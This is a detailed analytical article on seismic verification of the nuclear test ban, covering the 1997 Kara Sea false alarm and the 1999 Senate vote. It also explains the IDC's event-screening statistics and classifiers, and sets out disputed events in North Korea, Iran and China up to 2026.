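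Officials also had personal and institutional reasons not to retract the allegation. Sykes thought that once an allegation had travelled up the chain of command, senior officials found it difficult to say it was false. Some of Smith's sources blamed the CIA's reluctance to admit a blunder, along with a lingering distrust of what the Russian military was doing at the site. Bell's insistence that Washington had never accused Russia also made a retraction harder, because the government could hardly withdraw a charge it denied making.

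The uncertainty was even useful to the White House, where Bell argued that an unresolved event showed the value of a treaty that provides for consultations and on-site inspections. The point about consultations is fair, but as Keeny noted, an inspection would have helped much less because the treaty limits the search to 1,000 square kilometres around the event. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km, so inspectors would have searched the seabed without coming near the test site, which was at least 95 km from the event.

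The United States had been slow to drop a similar accusation before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Two AFTAC seismologists found early on that the official formula overestimated Soviet yields. Sykes served on an AFTAC panel that reviewed their work in the late 1970s, and he recalls that nobody asked the panel to meet again after a majority agreed with them. The accusation stood until 1988, when Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence of violations and the two governments measured each other's explosions at close range. Sykes took part in the dispute himself, but his account suggests that better analysis alone could not end it.

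### Two readings of the same event

Treaty supporters said the event proved that monitoring worked. The Arms Control Association's editorial equated the event with an explosion of about 100 tons, a tenth of the yield that the monitoring system was designed to identify, and the aftershock with one of about 10 tons. Critics concluded the opposite. The Center for Security Policy, a Washington group opposed to the treaty, said that Russia and others would exploit the uncertainty about low-yield tests and "almost certainly be able to escape detection" (quoted in *Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress; Medalia, 2001).

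The evidence on detection favours the supporters. The unfinished network detected the event and gave a good location within about an hour, although the best-placed array was under repair. In August 1998 nine of its stations, spread over five continents, located a 100-ton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan, according to the Acronym Institute. The aftershock is a weaker example, because the data centre did not list it.

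India gave the sceptics a better case on 13 May 1998, when it announced two tests with yields of 0.2 and 0.6 kilotons but no seismic signal appeared. Van der Vink and colleagues checked a station in Pakistan, 750 km from the test site, where an explosion of 10 tons should have been visible, or perhaps 100 tons if the ground had absorbed much of the energy. They concluded that India's figures were implausible. They had already estimated that its tests two days earlier released less than a quarter of the announced energy. The lack of a signal is strong evidence against a combined yield of 800 tons, but it can't show whether India exploded something much smaller.

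Identification is harder, and the supporters claimed too much about it. The editorial credited the international system with identifying the event as an earthquake, but the system's data centre does not make such judgements. The seismologists who made them relied heavily on Kevo and Amderma, two stations outside the network. Norwegian specialists still considered the source unresolved a year later. The event's location was the strongest evidence that Russia had not conducted a test. If the same earthquake had occurred directly under the test site, analysts would have had only a disputed P/S ratio and one aftershock as evidence that it was natural.

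That supports the sceptics' claim that small events are difficult to identify. It doesn't show that Russia could have tested unnoticed at this size, because the American error in 1997 was to suspect a test that hadn't happened. A real explosion of magnitude 3.5 at the site would have drawn at least as much suspicion. Senator Jon Kyl argued that governments rarely want to accuse their treaty partners of violations, but the Clinton administration protested to Moscow within four days, on bad evidence, when it was about to ask the Senate to approve this treaty.

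### Tests too small to register

The sceptics' best argument concerned explosions far smaller than the Kara Sea event. In a hydronuclear test, the chain reaction releases very little energy, perhaps the equivalent of a few kilograms of explosive or less. The treaty bans such tests, but seismometers cannot detect them. The table compares the sizes at issue, using yields and magnitudes for Novaya Zemlya from *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000). The second and last magnitudes are extensions of his figures.

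| Explosion at Novaya Zemlya | Equivalent well-coupled yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| One as strong as the Kara Sea event | 50 tons | 3.25 |
| One kiloton, muffled by a factor of 70 | 14 tons | about 2.8 |
| One as strong as the January 1996 event | 4 tons | 2.4 |
| Smallest likely to be detected on 23 September 1999 | under 1 ton | 1.84 |
| Hydronuclear test | 2 kilograms | about −0.2 |

In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999), Kyl said that decoupling could make a 1,000-ton test look like one of 14 tons, well below the threshold of detection. That may be true in poorly monitored parts of the world. At Novaya Zemlya, however, the signal would be almost a full magnitude unit above the threshold Sykes quotes, and slightly larger than the event of December 1992, which the regional stations recorded. Kyl would have had a stronger case if he had said that such a test might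 be hard to identify, because identifying so small an event is harder than detecting it. Sykes reports a strong consensus that the 1992 event was an earthquake, but specialists reached it only after detailed study.

Senator Trent Lott, the majority leader, made a much larger claim, that decoupling could make 70 kilotons look like one. Even then, the signal would be close to the minimum the network was designed to detect. The test would also need an enormous cavity. Sykes cites an estimate that fully decoupling 5 kilotons in salt at a depth of 820 metres requires a cavity 43 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so 70 kilotons at the same depth would need a cavity about 104 metres in radius, with a volume of nearly five million cubic metres.

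Supporters did not dispute that the smallest tests would go undetected. Bell said that anyone who wanted high confidence of detecting a hydronuclear test was "asking too much" of the treaty. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on nuclear weapons, told the same press conference that such tests had little military value. He had taken part in a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The review found that reducing a weapon's yield to two kilograms would require such drastic changes that designers would learn very little about the original. Kyl thought hydronuclear tests were very useful for understanding weapons physics, checking old warheads and keeping scientists in practice.

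Both sides could therefore accept the same detection limits and still disagree about the treaty. Seismologists can estimate how large an undetected explosion might have been, but deciding whether it would matter requires knowledge of weapon design, and the Kara Sea event provided no evidence on that question.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

The Senate took two years to vote on the treaty. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that the treaty was very low on the committee's list of priorities. He wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and with the Kyoto climate agreement. The Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests that May strengthened the opponents, and Lott said the tests showed that American ratification was irrelevant.

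On 30 September 1999 Lott abruptly proposed a debate and a vote within two weeks. According to Sykes, Kyl and other opponents had spent months quietly preparing briefing books, while the administration had done little to win over moderate Republicans. On 3 October the *Washington Post* reported a new CIA assessment that the agency could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Sykes says congressional staff had heard about the assessment before Lott scheduled the vote.

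The assessment concerned possible explosions at Novaya Zemlya that September. The *Washington Times* dated them to the 8th and the 23rd. Seismologists detected no event from the site on the 23rd, when the detection threshold was so low that a well-coupled explosion would have had to be smaller than a ton to go undetected. Sykes put the limit for a fully decoupled explosion at about 15 tons. He was campaigning for the treaty, but he based his figure on NORSAR's routine calculation of the smallest event its stations could detect.

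Verification was only one of the objections. Six former defence secretaries wrote that confidence in the American arsenal would decline without testing, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories expressed some uncertainty about its future. But 32 Nobel laureates in physics urged approval. Drell, who had sat on Tenet's panel, testified that the treaty could be effectively verified, so he evidently did not see the 1997 findings as a reason to reject it.

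When it became clear that the treaty would fail, 62 senators asked their leaders to postpone the vote, but this required unanimous consent and a few senators refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting present. Approval needed two-thirds of those present, or 67 votes.

Keeny and Sykes both warned in 1997 that equivocation about the Kara Sea event would hurt the treaty in the Senate. The treaty fell 19 votes short there in 1999, but nobody has shown that the false alarm changed any senator's vote. Kyl, who had spoken of "Russia's action" in August 1997, did not mention the event in his long speech against the treaty on 8 October 1999 and cited newer reports about Russia and China instead. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, blames the defeat on partisan divisions, miscalculation by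 the treaty's supporters and senators' failure to study the issues, though as an advocate of the treaty he has reason to play down objections to its substance.

Sykes later wrote that the officials who mishandled the 1997 event had "undoubtedly" gone on to misinform senators in 1999. His reason was that nobody had replaced or reprimanded them. He offered no evidence that the same people prepared both assessments.

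### The National Academies' thresholds

After the vote, the Clinton administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical objections. Its committee reported in 2002 that the IMS could detect and identify underground explosions in hard rock down to about 100 tons anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. It put the limit at 10 tons or less for some places, including Novaya Zemlya. It also judged that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons, even by decoupling.

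Sykes estimated that a nuclear explosion as strong as the Kara Sea event would have yielded 50 tons, five times the Academy's 10-ton limit for Novaya Zemlya. The committee was therefore more optimistic than Ringdal and his colleagues, who wrote in the same year that the P/S ratio still needed extensive calibration in that region. Nobody had digital records of nuclear explosions that small from the region to check the limit against.

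In 2012 a second committee examined the question from the point of view of someone trying to cheat. It found that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection by the IMS and other open networks to 10% or less. It also called for more research into how small an event regional stations can identify, especially where seismic waves fade quickly.

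Keeping the chance of detection to 10% is a demanding standard for a tester, while a monitoring agency usually wants to know what it will detect 90% of the time. If the chance of detection rises from 10% to 90% over half a magnitude unit, then by Sykes's figures for Novaya Zemlya, an explosion with a 90% chance of detection would have more than four times the yield of one with a 10% chance. Between those yields, neither the government monitoring for tests nor the tester could be confident of the outcome. Treaty sceptics tend to stress the monitor's uncertainty, while supporters stress the tester's. Hydronuclear tests have yields far below both levels.

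### What the false alarm cost

Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology (RFE/RL, 1997), but the CIA's November statement did not include one. The affair also put Washington publicly at odds with Britain and Norway, allies with excellent seismologists whose support it would need to expose a real violation.

Evidence that the accusation did lasting damage to relations with Moscow is harder to find. In October 1998 American and Russian specialists met in the Russian weapons town of Snezhinsk to rehearse an on-site inspection, as described in *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*. Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000. Nobody has shown that Russia would have done more to open its test site if the accusation had never been made, though it might have.

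Suspicion of Russian testing continued on other grounds. Medalia writes that American intelligence experts were bitterly divided in 2001 over whether Russia was conducting hydronuclear tests. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Renewed US-Russian Controversy over Nuclear Testing*, an intelligence committee under President George W. Bush again concluded, from work at Novaya Zemlya that matched the pattern of earlier preparations, that Russia was preparing a nuclear test. No known test followed. Lewis, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recalls that the head of Russia's nuclear agency accused the United States of conducting secret low-yield tests too.

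The original charge also persisted after it was withdrawn. Medalia told Congress in a March 2001 briefing that some people still suspected a low-yield Russian test in August 1997. More than a decade after the event, The National Interest's *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?* quoted the Pentagon's phrase about "explosive characteristics" as part of its evidence that Russia had been cheating.

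## How the monitoring system screens events

In March 1997 the prototype data centre began publishing measurements that help to tell explosions from earthquakes. It could locate the Kara Sea event that August, but it had no routine for deciding whether an event deserved a closer look. Event screening, which applies fixed cut-offs to such measurements, started on 31 July 1998, according to North and Stead in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*. The IDC in Vienna took over from the prototype in February 2000, and its software now screens every event immediately after the Reviewed Event Bulletin is released.

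### What it means to screen an event out

The treaty's Protocol gives the IDC the task of screening events, and Annex 2 to the Protocol lists measurements it can use. These include location, depth, first motion and the size of the surface waves relative to the body waves for seismic events, and signs of a bubble pulse for events in the ocean. The list is not exhaustive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 2 to the Protocol*, and it gives no cut-off values. Experts have had to work those out since, and in 2015 Selby still called the IDC's four criteria experimental and provisional.

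*mb Variations* (Keeble and Selby, 2021) defines screening as starting from the hypothesis that an event was an explosion and looking for grounds to reject it. The IDC screens the event out if its measurements would be very unlikely for an explosion. Otherwise the event stays on the list, but this does not establish that it was a nuclear test. It may look like an explosion, or the stations may have recorded too little of it to tell.

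The IDC deliberately keeps the chance of wrongly screening out an explosion very small, even though many harmless events then remain (Anderson, Patton and colleagues, 2011, *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*).

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham describe the current procedure in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*. It puts each event into one of four categories. They use data from 2012 to 2024 to estimate the share of events expected in each category in a normal year.

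| Category | Condition | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | mb of 3.5 or more, but no criterion could be applied | 19% |
| Not screened out | At least one criterion applied, and none rejected an explosion | 14% |
| Screened out | At least one criterion rejected an explosion | 32% |

The IDC removes only the last group from its screened bulletin. About two-thirds of all events therefore remain, most of them because they were too small or too poorly recorded to test.

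### Depth, water and the P/S ratio

The default cut-offs appear in *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (2000), a manual by SAIC, the contractor that documented the data centre's software. Governments can request a screened bulletin with different settings, so two governments might receive different lists of the events left after screening, even though the measurements are the same.

The depth criterion screens out an event if the whole confidence interval for its depth lies below 10 km, much deeper than any test shaft. The default confidence level is 97.5%, so the calculated depth must exceed the limit by about two standard deviations. If the depth comes from ordinary arrival times, the software also adds 20 km to the uncertainty, because the assumed wave speeds may be wrong. The calculated depth must then exceed 30 km by about two standard deviations, which means about 40 km if the standard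 deviation is 5 km.

Analysts can avoid the extra 20 km if they find depth phases, which are echoes from the surface above the source. The defaults require at least three, each at least twice as strong as the noise. The delay between the direct wave and its echo must also vary by at least 1.5 seconds, since a real echo's delay grows with distance from the source. This requirement protects against mistaking another wave for the echo. Because of that risk, Fisk, Conrad and Jepsen, in *Development of Improved Capabilities for Depth Determination*, went back to the waveforms to check whether the bulletin's depth phases were genuine.

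The drawback is that few shallow earthquakes qualify. For a source 24 km down, the delay changes by only about 0.7 seconds between stations 30 and 90 degrees away, and a change of 1.5 seconds requires a depth of roughly 45 km. The August 1986 earthquake near Novaya Zemlya, at a depth of about 24 km, would have failed the depth criterion by either route. A specialist can defend that depth after studying the event in detail, but an automatic rule has to be safe for tens of thousands of events that nobody has studied in that way.

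The hydroacoustic criterion relies on the fact that an explosion in the ocean is extremely loud, while an earthquake beneath the seabed usually puts much less energy into the water. The software applies it only if three conditions hold:

- The whole 90% error ellipse lies offshore.
- The water is more than 500 metres deep everywhere inside the ellipse.
- Sound could travel unobstructed from the area to at least one of the network's hydrophones.

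If the sound energy is then below 10 decibels, the IDC screens the event out, unless the software finds strong enough signs of a bubble pulse in the spectrum.

The fourth criterion uses regional P/S ratios and has been the most problematic. The prototype centre introduced it in July 2000 together with the hydroacoustic criterion. Its default confidence level was 99.5%, stricter than the 97.5% for depth, presumably because the ratio varies so much between regions. Some underground nuclear explosions have produced P/S ratios as low as those of earthquakes on similar paths. Working Group B, the member states' verification committee, eventually decided against using the criterion because it raised the risk of screening out an explosion. The IDC still computes and stores the score, but it does not affect an event's category.

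The member states thus came to doubt the ratio as an automatic rule applied worldwide, much as Ringdal had questioned the ratio measured at Kevo for the Kara Sea event. The ratio can still be useful to a seismologist who has calibrated it for a particular station and area.

### North Korea and the mb:Ms line

Coyne and colleagues called the comparison of mb with Ms the most effective screening technique at the IDC. In its original form, the rule screened out an event if its Ms was clearly above the line

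Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

where "clearly" meant that the 97.5% confidence limit also had to be on the earthquake side.

Fisk, Bottone and colleagues (2000), in *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*, tested this rule and the others on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, including two Chinese nuclear tests. They also applied the criteria to 45 past explosions in Nevada and 48 at the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. Even a perfect score on those 93 explosions would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and would provide little evidence about explosions in other kinds of rock.

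North Korea's tests exposed the problem. For the test of 25 May 2009, the IDC's bulletin gave an mb of 4.5 from 45 stations and an Ms of 3.6 from 15, according to Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*. The default settings assume that a single station's reading of either magnitude has a standard deviation of 0.3. The calculation then runs as follows:

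1.25 × 4.5 − 3.6 = 2.03

standard error = √(1.25² × 0.3²/45 + 0.3²/15) = 0.096

upper confidence limit = 2.03 + 1.96 × 0.096 = 2.21

The IDC would have screened out the event, an announced nuclear test, if the upper limit had been below 2.20. The event stayed on the list by about 0.01 magnitude units, and rounding in the published magnitudes could make a larger difference. With the values of 4.51 and 3.56 that Kitov and Rozhkov list, the margin is still only 0.06. The 2006 test had come similarly close to being screened out.

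Koch, who worked at Germany's national data centre, then looked for errors in the surface-wave readings. One station's value came from a signal that did not rise above the noise. The high readings came almost entirely from stations to the west and northwest of the test site. He found seven more stations with usable surface waves, all in roughly the same direction, and adding them raised the average Ms to 3.74. The upper confidence limit would then have been about 2.06, and the original rule would have screened out a nuclear explosion.

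It is odd that more data should have made the result worse. Part of the reason is the slope of the line. But the standard error also treats every reading as an independent estimate of the same quantity, so that it shrinks steadily as stations are added. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that some errors affect all the stations at once. If the rock around the source favours surface waves, or the depth is wrong, the readings are all shifted together, and averaging a hundred of them won't help. They therefore split the error into two parts:

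Ms at one station − mb = expected value + model error + station noise

Here the model error is the same for every station that records the event, while the station noise varies by station. The sizes of both were estimated from 59 Soviet, Chinese and French nuclear explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events, by repeatedly drawing random samples from 1,906 station records. The slope is 1 instead of 1.25, as Neil Selby and two British colleagues had recommended after the North Korean tests.

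Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, presented a version of this test to Working Group B. For an explosion, they expected Ms to be 1.4 below mb on average. The variance of the model error was 0.15 and that of the station noise was 0.1. The test statistic is the distance of an event from the expected value, measured in standard errors:

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

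where n is the number of stations that measured Ms. For the 2009 test they used an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687 from 27 stations:

Z = (3.687 − 4.62 + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.0037) = 0.467 / 0.392 = 1.19

An explosion would produce a value at least this high about 12% of the time, so the value is not a good reason to reject an explosion. If the whole variance of 0.25 were treated as station noise, the standard error would fall to 0.096 and Z would rise to 4.9. An analyst would then conclude with high confidence that the nuclear test was not an explosion. The new slope would not have prevented this mistake, which comes from how the statistical test treats the error.

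With many stations, the revised test effectively screens out events above the line Ms = mb − 0.64 at the 97.5% level. This line meets the old one near mb 6.2 and is higher below that point, so a small event now needs stronger surface waves to be screened out. Including Koch's extra stations would no longer screen out the event, because an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.74 from 19 stations give a Z of 1.6, below the required 1.96.

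More cautious screening leaves more earthquakes on the list. According to Villagrán and colleagues, the share of events "not screened out" rose from 3.9% in 2009 to 10% in 2010 and 14% in 2012. A stricter mb:Ms rule would have this effect, and Koch wrote in 2010 that a review of the criteria was under way. But the share of events with insufficient data fell from 29% to 18% over the same period, so much of the increase may come from events that the IDC could not previously test.

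Researchers are still studying why North Korea's explosions had high Ms values. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) investigated why the comparison had failed to identify some of them. The measurement of mb is not entirely settled either. Keeble and Selby found early signs that mb could be inconsistent from one event to another because of differences among the network's instruments and in how the rock absorbs waves.

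### Combining the criteria

Under the IDC's procedure, any one criterion can screen out an event. This makes sense because the criteria catch different earthquakes. A deep earthquake, for example, has weak surface waves and can resemble an explosion in the mb:Ms test, but the depth criterion will screen it out. However, each criterion also adds a chance of wrongly screening out an explosion. For an explosion at the limit of two independent criteria, each with an error rate of 2.5%, the chance that at least one wrongly screens it out is 4.9%.

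Anderson and Selby proposed two standard ways to deal with this. Tippett's method keeps the rule that one strong result is enough but makes each test stricter. To hold the combined error at 2.5% with two tests, each may have an error rate of only 1.3%. Fisher's method adds up the evidence instead. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities that an explosion would produce results at least as earthquake-like as those observed, the combined statistic is

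X = −2 (ln p1 + ln p2)

If both probabilities are 0.04, the event would stay on the list under the present procedure because neither is below 0.025. Fisher's method combines them to give X = 12.9, which an explosion would reach or exceed only about 1.2% of the time, so the event would be screened out. Like a seismologist's judgment, the method can find two results convincing together even when each narrowly misses the threshold.

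The method assumes that the errors are independent, but depth and mb:Ms are not completely independent, because an error in depth also affects the expected strength of the surface waves. Anderson and Selby demonstrated the combination with real magnitudes but simulated depth results, so the proposal still needed testing on the IDC's own data.

### How many events are left to explain

During its five years of continuous operation, the prototype centre listed 99,212 events, or roughly 20,000 a year. A rule that cleared 99% of them would still leave about 200 a year, or four a week, and a government that treated every uncleared event as suspicious would have to explain each one.

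Almost none of the events left after screening would be tests. Graham and Le Bras's *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* counts 666,465 reviewed events between 2000 and 2020, of which six were North Korean nuclear tests. That is one known test for every 111,000 events. Even if a screening rule cleared 99 percent of the other events and never cleared a test by mistake, about 1,100 events that weren't tests would remain for each test.

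The actual procedure screens out far fewer events than this, and the finished network lists more events, between 34,000 and 39,000 in most years. In a year with 36,000 events, based on the shares given by Villagrán and colleagues, about 5,000 would be "not screened out", 6,800 would have insufficient data and 12,600 would be too small to consider.

The "not screened out" category holds 14% of all events. If every nuclear test ended up in it, then by the odds rule the label would multiply the odds of a test by about seven, from one in 111,000 to one in 16,000. "Insufficient data" should change the odds even less, because any event that few stations recorded would be likely to receive that label, whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

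Screening is also most effective for large events, which need it least. It removes about 95% of events above magnitude 6 but only 45% of those between 3.5 and 4, where 38% have insufficient data. A state that wanted to test in secret would aim for this lower range or try to stay below 3.5, where the IDC does not apply the criteria.

In practice governments don't work through thousands of unexplained events, because most are in places where nobody would expect a test. A national data centre that concentrates on a few known sites can examine every event near them, though it might overlook a test somewhere new. Governments seem to make limited use of the IDC's screening, since there were 117 subscriptions to the Reviewed Event Bulletin but only 15 to the version with the screened-out events removed. Villagrán and colleagues consider screening very important for verification, but note that the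 IDC's training courses for national centres have no lectures or exercises on it.

Radioactive particles and gases could narrow the list much further, but only if analysts can connect them with the right event. The IDC has an experimental tool that traces the air in a sample back over the preceding two weeks and finds the seismic and acoustic events it could have passed over. *Analysis of Data Fusion between Waveform Events and Radionuclide Detections* (Fernández-Godino, Lucas and Myers, 2022) examined the tool's output for 2021, a year with no known nuclear test. Out of 38,037 events, 20,924 had at least one possible link to a radionuclide detection, with an average of 23 links for each of those events.

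Almost all of these links must be coincidences. Reactors and medical isotope plants release the same kinds of material, and the monitoring station at Takasaki in Japan lies downwind of many such sources in a region with many earthquakes. If 55% of harmless events have a link, a link can multiply the odds of a test by at most 1.8. A sample whose isotope ratios could come only from a bomb would be far stronger evidence, but the tool counts any detection. Fernández-Godino and colleagues warned policymakers about the "exceedingly high probability of false association".

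### The Kara Sea event under these rules

Whether the IDC would have screened the Kara Sea event depends on which magnitude it used. The prototype centre's figure of 3.9 and the 3.6 given in *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* are both high enough for screening, but Sykes's corrected value of 3.25 is too low. An automatic procedure would have used the centre's own figure and so applied the four criteria to the event.

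| Criterion | What was available in 1997 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The centre had fixed the depth at zero | No score |
| mb against Ms | No measured surface waves | No score |
| Hydroacoustic | Water about 400 metres deep, less than the required 500 | Not applied |
| P/S ratio | Best evidence from Kevo, outside the network | Not used under current practice |

The event would have gone into the "insufficient data" category. The IDC also records whether an event's error ellipse lies on land or at sea, so it would have labeled this one "offshore", but it doesn't screen out events based on that label.

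Better analysis would not have changed the event's category much. Schweitzer and Kennett later estimated a depth of 17.6 km, well short of the 30 km that the default rule requires. Surface waves from ARCESS might not have helped either, had the array been working. For an event with an mb of 3.6 measured at a single station, the revised test would have required an Ms of at least 3.2. The similar event of June 1995 had an mb of 3.5 and an Ms of only 2.4 at ARCESS, which gives a Z of 0.6 and leaves an explosion entirely possible.

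The rules would neither have cleared the event nor supported the phrase "explosive characteristics". An official who looked up the entry would have found a location at sea and a label that the IDC now gives to nearly 7,000 events a year. The label is neutral and would have been hard to present as a sign of cheating, at least to someone who knew how common it was. But event screening would not have stopped officials from putting the wrong coordinates in the CIA's alert.

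### Automated classifiers

The IDC has long used machine learning for an earlier step. In 1994 the prototype centre introduced neural networks to identify the type of each arriving wave at stations with a single set of sensors. Analysts still had to check their output. Around 2000, analysts rejected about half of the events that the automatic system as a whole had put together, and added by hand roughly a tenth of the events in the final bulletin. None of the four scores that now determine an event's screening category comes from a trained classifier.

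Researchers have developed classifiers to identify the source of a seismic event. A team of earth scientists and statisticians at the Australian National University tested one on 140 explosions and 1,149 earthquakes. The science news site EarthSky reports an accuracy of about 99%. The team considers the method fast enough for near-real-time monitoring. It uses ordinary seismic data and requires no new instruments.

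An accuracy of 99% on this collection means about 13 mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed tests. Labeling every event an earthquake would already give 89% accuracy. If all 13 mistakes were earthquakes labeled as explosions, the false alarm rate would be 1.1%, or more than 200 a year among 20,000 events. If all 13 were explosions labeled as earthquakes, there would be no false alarms, but the classifier would have missed 9% of the tests.

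Another difficulty is that explosions made up about 11% of the events in the collection, against one in 111,000 in the IDC's bulletins. Suppose a Bayesian classifier uses the mix in such a collection as its prior and gives a new event a 99% probability of being an explosion, or odds of 99 to 1. Dividing those odds by the collection's odds of 140 to 1,149 gives a likelihood ratio of about 810. If the event is an arbitrary one from the worldwide bulletin, its odds of being a nuclear test are then about 1 to 137. The same output would be alarming for an event under an active test site, where the prior odds are much higher. A classifier would therefore be more useful to governments if it reported the likelihood ratio instead of only a probability, so that they could supply the prior themselves.

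Another approach is to calculate an event's moment tensor, six numbers that describe the forces at the source and can distinguish an outward push from slip on a fault. The usual method finds the moment tensor that best fits the recorded waves, but when the signal is weak, quite different sources may fit almost equally well. *Robust Explosion Screening Based on Moment Tensor Angular Distance* describes a method that considers all possible moment tensors and weights each by how well it fits, giving a range of plausible source types with an explicit uncertainty. The paper reports reliable results in comparisons of known explosions with nearby earthquakes, even at low magnitudes and with noisy records.

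Weighting many possible moment tensors deals with a weakness that a single best fit would hide, but the method still relies on a model of the rock between source and station. The Kara Sea event shows the risk, since no single regional model fitted all its S waves. An error in the model would affect every moment tensor considered, and more careful weighting would not remove it.

The best evidence that a classifier can work in a new region comes from North Korea. The Australian team's method identified all six of the country's tests, according to EarthSky, although much of the record of past explosions that such methods depend on comes from Nevada. This is encouraging, particularly because the mb:Ms comparison worked so poorly on North Korean tests. But six successes out of six are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence, and all six tests were larger than the Kara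 Sea event. The lack of high-frequency records of small nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya limits any classifier there, as it did the P/S ratio, and a test ban should prevent the explosions that would supply new records.

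## Disputed events since 1997: North Korea, Iran and Lop Nur

### North Korea, May 2010

North Korea's six known tests were all large enough for stations around the world to record. It may also have set off a far smaller nuclear explosion in May 2010, between its second and third announced tests. The suspicion arose because stations in South Korea, Japan and the Russian Far East detected radioactive xenon, or isotopes it decays into, in mid-May in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. Officials in Seoul reported the xenon but ruled out a test because no seismometer had recorded one.

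Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish radionuclide specialist, argued in 2012 that the samples did fit a small nuclear test on about 11 May. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140 at a known rate, so the ratio of the two can be used to estimate when fission occurred. De Geer thought the ratio in the samples indicated a sudden burst of fission, which an explosion explains more easily than a steady leak from a reactor.

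The seismologists David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards then searched the records of a station in northeastern China for signals that resembled those of the announced tests. They found none on the five days that De Geer's scenarios had suggested, so any well-coupled explosion near the test site on those days was probably smaller than about a ton. In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a seismic event of about magnitude 1.5 near the test site on 12 May, a day the earlier search had not covered. From its P/S ratios they concluded that it was a nuclear explosion of roughly three tons. In 2017 Kim, Richards, Schaff and Karl Koch compared the event with known explosions and earthquakes in the region and judged it a small earthquake.

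The date and place of the event are weaker evidence for an explosion than they seemed, because earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 are about a hundred times as common as those of magnitude 3.5. The seismic case for a test is now weak, but if the event was an earthquake, the isotopes still need an explanation. North Korea may have fired a device too small or too well muffled to register, or the isotopes may have come from other nuclear activity.

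### Iran, October 2024

On the evening of 5 October 2024, an earthquake of about magnitude 4.5 shook Semnan province in northern Iran. Iran had fired a large salvo of missiles at Israel four days earlier. Social media users, and then some news outlets, spread the rumour that the earthquake was Iran's first nuclear test.

This case was much easier for seismologists because the event was about as large as North Korea's 2009 test, well above the size at which the IMS can identify an explosion. In a 2025 analysis, Benjamin Fernando of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues found that slip on a gently sloping reverse fault explained the waves. Such faults are common in the area, where the Arabian plate pushes into Eurasia. Many reports quoted a depth of about 10 km, but this was less useful because it may have been an assumed value.

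Seismologists do not find the rumour credible. It spread anyway because the people repeating it based their reasoning on the political situation at the time, and because a fault solution takes months to publish.

### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

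Earlier American statements were more guarded. Liang quotes a State Department report of August 2019, which said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but did not call this a violation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* describes similar concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, in the 2020 report. That report also accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors and referred readers with clearance to classified documents, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026). Trevithick writes in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) that the compliance report of April 2025 did not mention such a test.

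The reason for the timing of the charge is unclear. A former senior US official told CNN that the information about 2020 had been declassified, which suggests that the government already had it and chose to publish it. Analysts may also have become more confident. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) note that the United States set off conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 to learn what a small, concealed nuclear test would look like. They suggest that the results may have helped analysts interpret the older data.

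Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first technical details on 17 February. A station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT, which Yeaw placed at Lop Nur. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Six days later he told the Conference on Disarmament that it was "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* also reports that he argued the signal came from a single shot. Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, so a single shot would make a quarry blast less likely.

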